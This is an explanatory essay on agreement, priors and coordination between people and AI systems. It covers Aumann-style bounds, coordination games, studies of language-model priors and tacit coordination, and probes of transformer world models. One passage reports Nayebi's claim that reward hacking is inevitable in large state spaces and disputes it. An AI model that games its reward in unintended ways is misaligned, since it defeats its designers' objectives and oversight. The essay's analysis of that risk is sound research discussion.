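Nayebi also proves lower bounds, which concern the hardest objectives and priors, not typical ones. In these cases any procedure at all needs on the order of MN² log(1/ε) bits. If the agents' final beliefs must also stay close relative to their prior distance, the bound rises to MN²(ν + log(1/ε)). A larger bound applies to procedures that construct a common prior in the way described above and in which no single bit changes the likelihoods by more than a constant factor:

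MN²(Dν + log(1/ε))

With a billion states and a prior distance of only 8/45, Dν is about 180 million. A slight difference in priors can therefore take a lot of work to settle when it is spread over many possibilities.

Nayebi concludes that nobody can feasibly encode all human values in an AI system, and that people should agree on a short list of objectives instead. The advice is sensible, but the lower bounds grow only in proportion to the number of objectives. They become impractically large if that number is enormous, for example comparable to the number of states.

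### Limited computation, noise and unknown evidence

These bounds limit the number of messages between agents who can calculate anything instantly. Nayebi also considers agents who can only evaluate the score of a given state and draw samples from one another's priors, and whose messages contain small random errors, no larger than a fraction of ε. For these agents, the time the procedure needs grows exponentially with the number of states. Even with a common prior, two agents, one task and a loose standard of agreement, the estimated number of operations is a 1 followed by about 19 trillion zeros. This is an upper bound for one procedure, so it doesn't rule out a faster one. Nayebi proves convergence for errors that become steadily rarer as they get larger, but reports that errors spread evenly over a range would not be enough.

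Another result shows why sampling is slow. If two priors differ only by a tiny amount ν, for instance because one agent thinks a rare disaster slightly more likely, the agents may need on the order of 1/ν samples before they exchange any messages, or about a million samples for a difference of one in a million. Nayebi infers that reward hacking, in which an AI system earns a high score in a way its designers didn't intend, is "globally inevitable" in large state spaces. The result doesn't establish this, because it shows only that rare disagreements can go unnoticed, not that a system will exploit them. But it does support Nayebi's recommendation to test dangerous situations deliberately rather than sample all situations evenly.

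The theory also assumes that every agent's partition is common knowledge. Ines knew what a phone record could show, but a person who consults an AI system doesn't know which situations it can tell apart, and its developers couldn't list them either. The version with limited agents instead assumes that each agent can sample the other's prior. This is more realistic for the person, who can ask an AI system the same question a thousand times, than for the system, which can't do that to a person. The agents also need the same finite list of states, and a person and an AI system may divide the world into different categories.

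The hardest assumption to defend is that both parties are willing to move to a common prior. Ines and Tom could split the difference at 5/12, but neither would have learned anything. Hanson's argument about the origins of priors gives Tom a better reason to move if he discovers that something irrelevant made him favour square 3. People can check for such influences more easily in an AI system than in each other, because its developers chose its training and can change it.

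Nayebi replies to such doubts that the framework is a best case, and that agreement can only get harder for agents who are less rational or less honest. This is fair for the lower bounds, but those bounds are for worst-case objectives and priors. As Nayebi acknowledges, real tasks may have a structure that makes agreement much easier.

### The prior selection problem

When different companies or governments deploy AI agents, nothing ensures that the agents have the same prior. Theorists of conflict between AI systems call this the prior selection problem. It can arise even if each agent faithfully pursues its owner's goals and the owners agree on what counts as a fair outcome. The usual analysis of games with private information follows Harsanyi in assuming a common prior, which avoids the problem.

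In the standard example, one agent threatens to do serious damage unless another hands over some resources. The target doesn't know whether the threatener has really committed itself to carrying out the threat. Suppose the target would lose 30 by giving in and 100 if the threat were carried out. It should then give in if it thinks the probability of a real commitment is above 0.3. The threatener believes the target puts this probability at 0.5, so it expects the target to give in and commits itself. In fact the target puts it at 0.2, so it expects to lose only 20 by refusing, and refuses. The threatener then carries out the threat, which is the worst outcome for both.

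A common prior would prevent this. If both agents used 0.5, the target would give in. If both used 0.2, the threatener would foresee the refusal and not commit itself. Either prior would avoid the damage here, provided the agents share it and can rely on sharing it.

The owners could build one agent together, or jointly design two agents that always draw the same conclusions from public information. More modestly, they could agree in advance on a formula that turns the evidence both sides have seen into a probability, and use it only when the stakes are high. Averaging the agents' own reports would work less well, because the target would gain by understating its belief that the threat is real.

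Critics have objected that the more general problem is that an agent doesn't know enough about its partner, and that different priors are only one example. They add that owners who could coordinate closely enough to agree on priors might as well deploy a single agent, and that outcomes should be fairly good if even one agent knows what its partner is like. Defenders reply that owners may be able to agree on a few principles but not on every situation their agents will meet. There are also good reasons to want many agents, since a single one would concentrate power and leave no fallback if it failed. The defenders' reply seems right, and the two sides differ mainly over the remedy. An agent that copes with a range of partners is useful where no agreement on priors is possible.

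Agents with different priors can have well-defined beliefs about each other's beliefs as long as they accept the same set of possible worlds. This is the reply to a more technical objection, that if A has beliefs about B, who has beliefs about A, then A must have beliefs about itself, which could make the whole model incoherent. A common prior isn't needed, though it makes the layers of belief much simpler.

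If one party is a person, designers can choose only the AI system's prior. An obvious choice is a human prior, which training on human text might already provide.

### Whose prior comes from human text

Whether an AI system has a human prior depends on which evidence the prior comes before. At the start of a conversation, a language model's prior includes everything it learned from the text it was trained to predict. At the start of training, that text was still new evidence, and the prior was the network's inductive bias, its tendency to generalize in some ways more readily than others. People get their inductive biases differently, from evolution and from growing up with a body among other people. A person and a language model could therefore read the same books and draw different conclusions about questions the books leave open.

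The text also has many authors. Suppose half of guidebook authors think it 90% likely that a lost hiker in the hills will head for a hut, and the other half think it 10% likely. A system that has learned to predict the next guidebook, without information about who wrote it, will act as if the probability were 50%, which none of the authors believes. If the wording of a question suggests one group of authors, the system's probability may move towards theirs. So "the human prior" could mean either an average that may match no person's prior or the prior of whichever group a prompt suggests, and people who write little have little influence on either.

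*AI alignment as a translation problem*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that developers should give AI systems human inductive biases from the start instead of building systems with fewer of these biases and trying to align them afterwards. The nine squares give this some support, since talk alone won't remove a difference that was there at the start. But someone would have to decide which human biases to copy, and people have some they would rather not pass on.

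Companies also train language models further after the initial training on text. OpenAI pioneered a method that adjusts a model towards the answers that human raters prefer. Anthropic also has the model criticize and revise its own answers using a written set of principles, which it calls a constitution. Such training can change the probabilities a model states, and it adds the preferences of the raters and the companies to those of the people who wrote the original text. Researchers would need to measure the same model before and after this training to find out how much the probabilities change.

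### Measured priors

Cognitive scientists often can't ask people for their priors directly, so they infer them from the predictions people make. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) proposes inferring language models' priors in the same way, then comparing them with those inferred for people. It points out that a Bayesian description can be useful even for a system that only roughly approximates Bayesian inference.

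Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, applied the idea to three small models. They gave each model random strings of letters and asked how far someone had shifted the alphabet to produce them. There are 26 possible shifts, and a random string is no evidence for any of them, so a model without a preference would give each a probability of 1/26. They estimated a prior for each model from the probabilities it gave to the possible answers. In this set-up, the estimate is close to an average of the model's log-odds over all the strings.

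The three priors differed, and none was uniform. Two versions of Google's Gemma 3 favoured a few small shifts, and the larger version strongly favoured one. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this may reflect the traditional Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter by three places. Meta's Llama 3.2 spread its probability more widely and gave more to large shifts. Training on human text evidently doesn't produce one standard prior. But the three models differ in size and had all gone through later training, so the experiment can't show which stage of training made their priors differ.

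Cheng and colleagues then used questions about people that the given information could not settle, so the right answer was "unknown". On questions about age, the larger Gemma model and Llama both gave "unknown" a low probability, but Gemma favoured the stereotyped answer over its opposite more strongly than Llama did. On questions about religion, the same Gemma model gave most of its probability to "unknown". A model's prior can therefore favour "unknown" on one subject and a stereotype on another. The study didn't include people, so it can't show whether any of these priors is close to a human one.

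Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, compared people's probability estimates with those of OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which newer models have since replaced. In the scenario, a man and a woman work at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. The models estimated the probability that the man was the doctor, both before and after learning that one of the two had performed surgery. They also estimated how many doctors and nurses perform surgery. The researchers collected 420 sets of answers from each model and compared them with those of 294 people from an earlier study.

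The median prior that the man was the doctor was 0.73 for GPT-4o, which the researchers describe as human-like, and 0.67 for Claude. The likelihoods differed more. Both models almost always answered that 0% of nurses perform surgery, while people tended to say that some do. Suppose a person and a model both start with a 0.7 probability that the man is the doctor, then learn that the woman performed surgery. If the person thinks that 40% of female doctors and 4% of female nurses perform surgery, the person's probability that the woman is the doctor rises to 0.81. If the model thinks that no nurses do, its probability should rise to 1. They would agree before the news and disagree after it because their priors differ on how often nurses perform surgery. In a similar problem about a pilot and a flight attendant, the starting points also differed, with both models more confident than people that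 the man was the pilot.

Vitali and Banaji also asked the models to rate someone who said that a man who had performed surgery was more likely to be a doctor than a woman who had. On a scale from 1 to 7, people's median ratings for intelligence, accuracy, fairness and justice were 3 or 4. GPT-4o's were 2 and Claude's were 1. The researchers call this hypocrisy, since the models had just used sex differences in their own estimates. But the models also almost always answered that nurses never perform surgery, which weakens the charge. If that answer is right, both the man and the woman are certainly doctors, and the statement is false. The researchers had predicted that Claude would give lower ratings than GPT-4o because of its constitution, but the two models differ in too many other ways for the result to show that the constitution was the cause.

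The order of the questions also affected the answers. When Claude estimated the likelihoods first, all 210 of its posteriors in the hospital problem were exactly 1. When it estimated them last, the median posterior was 0.95. GPT-4o showed a similar but smaller effect, and the effect in people was smaller still. To interpret Tom's announcement of 3/5, Ines needed to know his prior, and he had only one. But a person who wants to learn from a language model's probability may first have to know what else someone has asked the model in the same conversation.

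## Coordinating without talking

Agents often have to act together without first comparing probabilities. Suppose Ines and Tom's radios fail before they have arranged where to meet. There are huts in squares 3 and 4, and they want to end up at the same one, but neither cares which. Even if they have the same prior about the hiker, the weather and everything else on the map, and both know this, they may still have no idea which hut to walk to.

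### When rationality leaves the choice open

Suppose Ines and Tom each get 10 points if they meet and 0 if they don't. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which nobody could do better by changing only their own choice. Both going to square 3 is one equilibrium, and both going to square 4 is another. Ines should go to square 3 if she thinks Tom is more likely to go there. But Tom's choice depends on where he expects her to go, which depends on where he thinks she expects him to go. They can both reason this way correctly and never find a reason to prefer one square to the other.

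In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that people solve such problems by using cues that are not part of the payoffs. A focal point is an option that people choose because it stands out and they expect others to see that it does. Schelling asked people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York if the two had not agreed on a place or time. A majority chose Grand Central Station, and almost all chose noon. The respondents lived in New Haven, Connecticut, whose trains to New York arrive at Grand Central, which is probably part of why the station stood out.

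Judith Mehta, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden tested the idea in *The Nature of Salience* (1994). They asked one group of people to answer a series of questions, and asked another group to try to give the same answers as an unseen partner. When asked to name any day of the year, about 6% of the first group chose 25 December, compared with about 44% of the second. When asked to write down any positive number, the first group most often chose 7 (about 11%), while the second most often chose 1 (40%).

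The change from 7 to 1 shows that people who want to coordinate don't just predict what others like, since they would then have written 7. The number 1 is the smallest positive whole number, so a rule such as "take the first one" leads everybody to choose it. Theorists still disagree about how people find such answers. One account is that people start from what would come to another person's mind and reason a step or two beyond it. The other, called team reasoning, is that each person asks which rule would work best if both followed it.

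David Lewis built his 1969 account of convention on Schelling's work. *How inductive inferences can be grounded on salience alone* traces his ideas to the theory of "games of pure coordination", where the players' interests coincide completely. For Lewis, a convention is a regularity in behaviour that solves a recurring coordination problem. People conform because they expect others to, and they prefer to conform as long as others do. *Convention for One Thought (2026)*, which calls this arguably still the received view in philosophy, gives greetings as an example. Some groups shake hands, some bow and some kiss on the cheek. Any of these would work as long as the group settles on one, so its convention is arbitrary in the sense that it could have been different.

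A convention can grow out of a precedent, without explicit agreement. If Ines and Tom met at the hut in square 3 the last time their radios failed, they have a reason to go there again. But suppose that last time they were in other hills, and met at a hut that was both the highest and the nearest to the road. In these hills, those are two different huts. The precedent helps only if they both pick the same feature to repeat, so they need similar habits of generalizing as well as the same memory. Lewis's condition that people share inductive standards applies here too.

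### Why confirmations may not be enough

If Ines and Tom make a mistake in the hut problem, they only miss out on the 10 points they would have gained by meeting. Coordination is harder when acting alone is dangerous. *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) describes a case in which two players can't rationally act on a message, no matter how many times they confirm it to each other. The version below simplifies the paper's payoffs but uses the same reasoning.

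The hiker may be on a ledge. Two rescuers with a rope can bring the hiker down, but a rescuer who climbs alone is likely to fall. If the hiker is on the ledge, the payoffs are as follows, with Ines's first in each pair:

| | Tom climbs | Tom waits |
|---|---|---|
| Ines climbs | 10, 10 | −20, 0 |
| Ines waits | 0, −20 | 0, 0 |

If the hiker is somewhere else, anyone who climbs gets −20 and anyone who waits gets 0. Suppose Ines knows the hiker is on the ledge and thinks Tom will climb with probability q. Her expected payoff from climbing is then 10q − 20(1 − q), which is at least 0 only if q is at least 2/3.

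Both start with a probability of 1/2 that the hiker is on the ledge, and only Ines finds out whether the hiker is there. If so, Ines's radio automatically sends Tom a message, and each radio then confirms whatever it receives, including confirmations. Every message has a 1 in 10 chance of getting lost, and the exchange stops when one does. Ines and Tom each see how many messages their own radio has sent, and then decide without further contact.

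If Ines learns that the hiker is elsewhere, she waits. If Tom receives nothing, either the hiker is elsewhere (prior probability 1/2) or the hiker is on the ledge and the message got lost (prior probability 1/20). The chance that the hiker is on the ledge is therefore only 1/11, so Tom waits.

Suppose Ines has sent the first message and received no confirmation. Either her message got lost, which has a probability of 0.1, or it arrived and Tom's confirmation got lost, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The chance that Tom received nothing is therefore 0.1/0.19, or about 53%, and in that case he waits. So he climbs with a probability of at most about 47%, which is less than 2/3, and Ines waits too.

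Tom faces the same calculation if he has received Ines's message and confirmed it but heard nothing more. There is a 53% chance that his confirmation never arrived, in which case Ines will wait. Climbing is therefore too risky for him, so he waits too. That makes it too risky for Ines to climb after one confirmation, and then for Tom to climb after two messages, and so on, so both wait however many messages get through.

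A more reliable radio doesn't help. *Approximating Common Knowledge with Common Beliefs* (Oyama, 2015), a set of lecture slides, shows that if each message gets lost with probability ε, the chance that the other person missed the last message is 1/(2 − ε), which is always more than half. With a loss rate of one in a million, the radios would exchange a million messages on average, and Ines and Tom would still not climb. Each message adds one level to what they know about each other's knowledge, but common knowledge requires every level, and the exchange always stops.

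The result is hard to accept. Lederman (2017), in *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge*, discusses an older version in which two generals must attack together but can communicate only by sending a messenger through the enemy camp. He imagines them telling their queen afterwards that "with only seventeen messages, we just weren't ready to attack".

### When high confidence is enough

In 1989 the game theorists Dov Monderer and Dov Samet proposed replacing knowledge with sufficiently high probability. Morris (1999), in *Approximate common knowledge revisited*, defines an event as common p-belief between two people if both give it a probability of at least p, both give a probability of at least p to that fact, and so on indefinitely. When p is 1, this amounts to common knowledge, provided that neither person gives a probability of 1 to anything false.

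As with Lewis's public events, there is a finite way to check for common p-belief. It requires an event F such that, whenever F happens, both people give F a probability of at least p. If they also both give another event a probability of at least p whenever F happens, then that event is common p-belief when F occurs.

Suppose Ines's radio sends a single message and Tom's sends no confirmation. Let F be the event that the hiker is on the ledge and Tom has received the message. When F happens, Tom is certain of it, and Ines gives it a probability of 0.9. Ines and Tom therefore have common 0.9-belief that the hiker is on the ledge, well above the 2/3 that climbing requires. If Tom climbs whenever he gets the message, Ines will climb alone one time in ten. The risk is still worth taking, because she expects 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7 points from climbing, and Tom expects 10.

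So one unconfirmed message can support a rescue that any number of confirmations would prevent. The confirmations give each rescuer a new reason for doubt, because one of them is always waiting for a reply that didn't come. Morris points out that, more generally, extra information can lower the degree of common p-belief. In his example, which is built like the exchange of confirmations, an almost certain event never becomes common p-belief for any p of 1/2 or more. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) describes a variant of Rubinstein's game that avoids the problem by adding a mediator who informs both players in the same way. The players can then coordinate if messages rarely fail.

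How confident people need to be depends on the stakes. If the penalty for climbing alone were 5 points instead of 20, a probability of 1/3 would be enough, and Ines's 47% would justify climbing even with the automatic confirmations. A group that wants to coordinate can therefore reduce the penalty for mistakes instead of adding confirmations.

Oyama also sets out a general result about equilibria in which any player who changed their choice alone would do worse. Suppose a combination of choices is such an equilibrium. If the players very probably have common p-belief about the payoffs, with p close enough to 1, then there is an equilibrium in which they very probably make those choices. This holds even when the players have different priors. Agents who would go on disagreeing about a probability, as Ines and Tom did when he favoured square 3, can therefore still act together if each is confident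 enough about the situation and about the other's confidence.

But the result shows only that such an equilibrium exists. With a single message, both waiting is also an equilibrium, since neither wants to climb if the other won't. High common p-belief makes climbing reasonable if each expects the other to climb, but they may still need a focal point or a convention to form that expectation.

Lederman answers the paradox differently, by rejecting the assumption that the generals have common belief in each other's rationality. In his example, a general who has received four messages knows that his counterpart has received three, and thinks that any sensible person would attack after three. So he attacks, even though he can see that they lack common knowledge. Lederman constructs models in which both generals are rational, believe this of each other to any chosen finite depth, and attack. He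 also cites several experiments in which many people coordinated after finitely many messages. The two replies fit together, because someone who thinks the other is likely enough to act has a good reason to act, even if the other's reasoning is imperfect.

### What people infer from public events

In practice, people seldom count levels of knowledge. *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge* (De Freitas, Huang and Pinker, 2026) proposes that they combine a limited ability to think about thoughts about thoughts with a sense that some events are public. In the first study, 60 people read short stories about Edward and Sally. In one version of a story, the two are gardening together when a car crashes in front of them. In another, only Edward is in the garden, and Sally's roommate phones her to say that Edward saw the crash. In a third, the roommate then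 goes outside and tells Edward about the call. Each then knows that the other knows about the crash, but they don't have common knowledge of it.

Participants rated from 1 to 100 how certain they were that Edward was thinking various things. Across the public versions of three stories, the mean rating was 87.7 for the thought that the event had happened, 76.2 for a thought with two levels of knowledge (in the crash story, "Sally knows I'm aware of the car crash"), 74.1 for one with four levels and 72.5 for one with six. Someone who always drew the correct inference would have been equally certain at every depth. Participants became less certain, but most of the drop came when the thought first included what another person knew, and further levels made little difference. When the event was not public, they rated the deeper thoughts much lower.

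The researchers also presented a thought with 18 levels, too many for anyone to be expected to follow, and asked participants which of three commentators they agreed with. The first said that Edward and Sally had this knowledge however long the sentence became, the second said they didn't, and the third said there was no way to tell. After a public event, 63.3% agreed with the first. In a second study, 57 people watched cartoons of two security guards seeing a coffee spill. When the guards saw it in full view of each other, 89.5% agreed with the first commentator, compared with 17.5% when neither guard could see the other.

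People made two kinds of error. They sometimes lost track of the levels, and 13.3% of those in the first study denied the 18-level thought even after a public event. They also sometimes attributed nested thoughts that the story didn't justify. When only one character knew that the other knew, as when the roommate just telephones Sally, 23.3% accepted the 18-level thought. In the second study, the mean ratings for nested thoughts were between 30.2 and 35.5 when each guard saw the spill privately, but they should have been close to zero. De Freitas and Pinker made the same kind of error when designing the second study, and Huang noticed it.

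These results support the idea that people treat a public event as justifying any number of further levels of knowledge about what others know, though the participants judged fictional characters rather than coordinating with anyone themselves. In earlier experiments, participants made their own choices in a game where two hunters could risk pursuing large prey together or safely catch small prey alone. More people chose to cooperate after a public smoke signal than after a series of one-way messages.

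Coordination does not always depend on beliefs about what others believe. De Freitas and colleagues mention corals, which release their eggs and sperm together at the full moon without knowing anything about each other. Matching choices by two AI systems are therefore not enough to show that either has a model of the other.

### Agents trained with copies of themselves

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), by Micah Carroll and colleagues, describes early experiments with learned agents in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks prepare and deliver soup in a small shared kitchen. Agents that had learned by playing with copies of themselves scored highly with those copies but poorly with people. Agents trained with a model of human play, built from recordings of people's games, did better with people.

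Lewis's account explains the failure well. Two copies of an agent learning together can settle on any convention that works, such as which cook gives way in a corridor. A person who has never seen the convention gives way at the wrong moment, and an agent that has never trained with such a partner may not recover, so the two can get in each other's way even if both are competent cooks.

Later work found ways to reduce the problem without human data. In 2020 Hengyuan Hu and colleagues introduced "other-play", a training method that keeps agents from relying on arbitrary differences between equivalent options. In 2021 DJ Strouse and colleagues trained Overcooked agents with many different partners, including partly trained ones, and they played better with people than agents trained only with themselves did. These methods prepare an agent for unfamiliar conventions but don't teach it human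 ones. Language models, by contrast, are trained on human text, which is full of the associations that make an option stand out.

### Language models choosing with one another

In a 2010 study, Nicholas Bardsley, Mehta, Starmer and Sugden put 14 multiple-choice coordination questions to people in Amsterdam and another 14 to people in Nottingham. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues gave the same questions to more than 20 language models in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026). One Nottingham question offers Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night and Wednesday evening. Under the "pick" instruction, the model just chooses an option. Under "guess", it guesses a partner's choice, and under "coordinate", both partners score only if their choices match. The researchers ran each question 90 times on each model, using three random orders of the options.

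They measured success with the coordination index, which is the probability that two players drawn at random from a sample made the same choice:

CI = Σⱼ mⱼ(mⱼ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

Here n is the number of players, mⱼ is the number who chose option j, and the sum covers all m options. Multiplying CI by m gives the normalized index, which is about 1 if players choose at random and m if they all choose the same option. If 30 of 50 people choose Saturday night and 5 choose each of the other four options, CI is (30 × 29 + 4 × 5 × 4)/(50 × 49), or 0.39, and the normalized index is 1.94.

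The table gives average normalized scores for people and for two families of models, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. "Culture" marks a prompt that places the model and its partner in the city where people answered the questions.

| City and instruction | People | Llama | Qwen | Llama, culture | Qwen, culture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 | 2.34 | 2.98 |
| Amsterdam, guess | 1.27 | 1.79 | 1.82 | 2.58 | 3.00 |
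| Amsterdam, coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 | 2.59 | 2.80 |
| Nottingham, pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 | 2.48 | 2.47 |
| Nottingham, guess | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.11 | 2.47 | 2.58 |
| Nottingham, coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 | 2.66 | 2.31 |

Without the culture prompt, both families match or beat people on nearly every row. But people's scores rise steeply between "pick" and "coordinate", from 1.12 to 1.85 in Amsterdam and from 1.20 to 2.18 in Nottingham, while the models' scores rise much less. People choose differently once they have a partner to match. The models' answers are already alike when they aren't asked to match, so much of their success may come from giving the same answer repeatedly. On a question about prizes, the models score higher under "pick" (2.8) than under "coordinate" (2.71), while people's scores rise from 1.46 to 4.33. The AI systems have matching models of what stands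 out, but a high score doesn't show that those models are mutually known.

Coordination is harder between models from different families. When Aharon and colleagues pooled answers from Llama, Qwen and OpenAI's GPT-oss models, the models remained competitive with people in Amsterdam, but people clearly outperformed them in Nottingham under "guess" and "coordinate". The researchers say people also had this lead over models from a single family, but the averages for Llama don't support that claim. With the culture prompt, the pooled models matched or surpassed people in both cities.

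Longer reasoning did not clearly improve coordination in the two GPT-oss models whose reasoning length the researchers could vary, and coordination sometimes declined. The larger model often wrote increasingly elaborate arguments and then chose the first option on the list, although the order was random. The theory of coordination games would lead one to expect this. If the payoffs don't favour any option, reasoning about them for longer can't identify a better one, and it may turn up a cue that the partner won't notice. Asked to choose among 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number. With the culture prompt and a high level of reasoning, the larger GPT-oss model often chose 1978, the year the football club Nottingham Forest won the league. People guessing one another's choices mostly chose 2000.

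### Language models choosing with people

Two groups can have the same coordination index without ever choosing the same option. One Nottingham question offers a choice of Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. People mostly chose Florida, and scored 2.88 in the "coordinate" condition. When a prompt advised the models to choose the option most unlike the others, they almost always chose Ontario, the only one outside the United States, and scored 2.86. A person and a model that each relied on what worked within their own group would usually fail to match. On the question about prizes, people overwhelmingly chose to win money, while the same prompt led models to favour "win nothing".

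Some of these differences may come from the instructions rather than from ignorance of human culture. The basic instructions for "guess" and "coordinate" described each model's partner as another language model, so the model had no particular reason to answer as a person in Nottingham would. The culture prompt mentioned the city and made the partner a local person. With it, the models chose Saturday night in nearly all cases and scored 4.74 out of 5, so they could use the human focal point once the prompt made it relevant. But because the prompt made both changes at once, the experiment can't show how much each contributed to the gain. The prompt also didn't help with Florida, which suggests that some human cues remain hard for these models to find.

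Aharon and colleagues tested this more directly by mixing people's answers with those of the larger GPT-oss model and comparing the mixed sample's score with the score for people alone. Under "coordinate", adding the model lowered the normalized index by 0.54 in Amsterdam and 0.87 in Nottingham. With the culture prompt, the losses shrank to 0.09 and 0.49. The mixed sample also contains pairs of people and pairs of the model's own answers, so these figures don't isolate pairs of one person and one model. Still, they show that adding models that coordinate well with one another to a group of people can make the group coordinate less well.

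Models did better with people when the game contained a visible cue. In the Bargaining Table, two players separately decide who should get each of several discs on a nine-by-nine board. If they agree on a disc, the chosen player gets its value, and if they disagree, both lose a fifth of it. When a GPT-oss model was paired with the recorded choices of university students, the model and the student together earned about 61 points, compared with about 51 for two students. The model behaved much like a simple strategy that gives each disc to the nearer player. Both players can see the distances marked on the board, so neither needs to know where the other comes from.

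The study also included 65 real searches for missing hikers. A model saw a map of the terrain around the search's starting point and predicted where searchers found the hiker. The best of four prompts about landmarks and human movement reduced the average error by only 11 metres across all the cases. In the 36 cases that GPT-5.5 had classified as ending near a prominent feature, that prompt reduced the error from 2,580 to 2,410 metres. But GPT-5.5 had classified the cases using maps that showed where the hiker was found, which rescuers don't know during a search.

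## Whether predictive AI systems contain models of the world

A language model can name the hut that most people would name without containing anything like a map of the hills. It may only have learned which answers usually follow such a question. To find out whether an AI system has a model that a person could share, researchers have to examine more than how often its answers are right.

### Three claims about a predictive system

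Someone who says that a system "has a world model" may mean that it predicts well, that its internal states track the states of the world, or that it extrapolates to new tasks as a system with such a model would. People often treat evidence for one of these claims as evidence for all three.

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a program that predicts well without a model of the world. In the paper's version of Connect-4, two players take turns dropping discs into seven columns until every column is full. A move is legal if its column has room. The program ignores all earlier moves and always gives each column a probability of 1/7. If each column can hold 1,000 discs, the program predicts a legal move in more than 99% of all possible positions, because few positions have a full column. A test that counted legal moves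 would rate it as nearly perfect, but the program doesn't keep track of the discs and would be useless for a new task such as identifying the tallest column.

Accurate prediction doesn't guarantee a good model of the world in less artificial cases either. Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints*, points out that an internal state can be good enough for predicting observations but leave out distinctions that matter for choosing actions. Kim also restates the standard result that a system that only observes events can learn which of them go together without learning what would happen if someone intervened. For instance, it may correctly predict a storm from a falling barometer but wrongly predict that pushing the needle down will bring rain. Data about interventions can close this gap, so the result doesn't imply that every predictive system has it.

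### A board inside an Othello player

Early evidence that a predictive system can track the world internally came from Othello, a game in which two players place discs on an eight-by-eight board and turn over each other's discs. In 2023 Li, Hopkins and colleagues published experiments in which transformers, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, learned to predict the next move from records of games. Each record listed only the squares where players had put their discs, so the networks never received the rules or a picture of the board. Their predicted moves were nearly always legal. The researchers also trained a probe, a small separate model, which did well at working out the position on the board from a network's internal activity.

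A successful probe shows that the network contains the information, but not that it uses that information. A probe's result also depends on how researchers describe the board. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues got different results when they labelled each disc by its colour than when they swapped the colours according to whose turn it was.

Vafa and colleagues therefore tested whether two of these networks predicted moves consistently with the board position. One network had been trained on championship games and the other on synthetic games, and both had done well on the earlier tests. If two openings lead to the same position, a network should allow the same continuations after both. If they lead to different positions, it should identify continuations that are legal after only one. On the same-position test, where a perfect score is 1, the network trained on synthetic games scored 0.98 and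 the one trained on championship games scored 0.00.

The difference showed when the researchers replaced about one move in ten with another legal move chosen at random. The network trained on synthetic games still completed 97% of games without an illegal move, but the one trained on championship games completed only 5%. Championship players rarely move at random, so that network had probably seen few positions like these.

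### A street map with impossible roads

Vafa and colleagues also trained transformers to give directions in Manhattan. They took the starting points and destinations of real taxi rides and worked out routes on a street map with 4,580 intersections. Each training example gave a start, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" or "southeast". One transformer learned from the shortest routes, another from the shortest routes after street lengths were randomly changed to imitate traffic, and a third from random walks.

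For journeys outside the training data, 96% to 99% of the networks' routes were possible to drive. The network trained on the shortest routes found the shortest route 97% of the time. A probe could usually identify the current intersection from a network's internal activity. The table compares these successes with the results of two harder tests.

| Training data | Probe finds the intersection | Same-state test (1 is perfect) | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, detours at 10% of turns |
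|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 91% | 0.10 | 99% | 8% |
| Shortest routes with traffic | 92% | 0.05 | 96% | 3% |
| Random walks | 99% | 0.50 | 99% | 100% |

The same-state test takes two routes to the same intersection, with the same destination, and checks whether the network allows the same directions after both. Even the network trained on random walks failed for half the intersections and destinations tested. In the detour test, the researchers sometimes replaced the network's next direction with another legal one that still left a way to reach the destination. A driver with a good map would look for another route, but the networks trained on efficient routes almost always failed.

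The researchers sampled 6,400 journeys from each network and used an algorithm to reconstruct the street map that the directions implied. The algorithm started with Manhattan's intersections in their real places and no streets, then followed each list of directions one turn at a time. If the next direction was "north" and the map already had a street labelled "north" leaving the current intersection, the algorithm followed it. If the map had no such street but the real city did, the algorithm added the real one. If the city had none either, the algorithm added a false street labelled "north" from the current intersection to another within a fixed distance, such as half a mile, choosing the one from which it could follow the remaining directions for longest. It abandoned a route if an intersection had no room for another street, or if the route ended in the wrong place.

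These rules favour the network, because the algorithm draws a false street only when the real streets can't account for a route. The maps still looked little like Manhattan. On the one from the random-walk network, some streets labelled "northwest" ran east, and others would have needed flyovers to cross the streets below. To test whether the network might have the right map and just make occasional errors, the researchers took correct routes, added random errors at the network's rate, and reconstructed a map from the result. That map was much closer to the real one.

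The algorithm reconstructed the impossible map from the networks' directions, so the map doesn't directly show what is inside a network. Another algorithm would have drawn different false streets. The researchers chose starts and destinations at random for this exercise, and only 65% to 80% of the networks' routes were valid, though maps drawn from more typical journeys looked similar. The detour test is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on how anyone draws the map. The random-walk network did very well on that test, so a network can have an incoherent map by one measure and still handle most detours.

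### Five laws of gravitation

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested extrapolation more directly with a method they call an inductive bias probe. It gives the network a few examples of a new task and examines how the network fills in the rest. It doesn't look inside the network, unlike the probes for Othello boards.

To apply it to Othello, the researchers made 100 small sets of examples. In each set they gave every board position a random label, 0 or 1, so that two games leading to the same position always had the same label. They fine-tuned the network on each set, which means training it further, and then had it predict labels for other games. No single answer is right for a position whose label the network hasn't seen. But a network that extrapolates from the board should treat games alike when they lead to the same position, and tell them apart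 when they don't. The probe measures both tendencies over all the sets:

R-IB = P(same prediction | same state)

D-IB = P(different predictions | different states)

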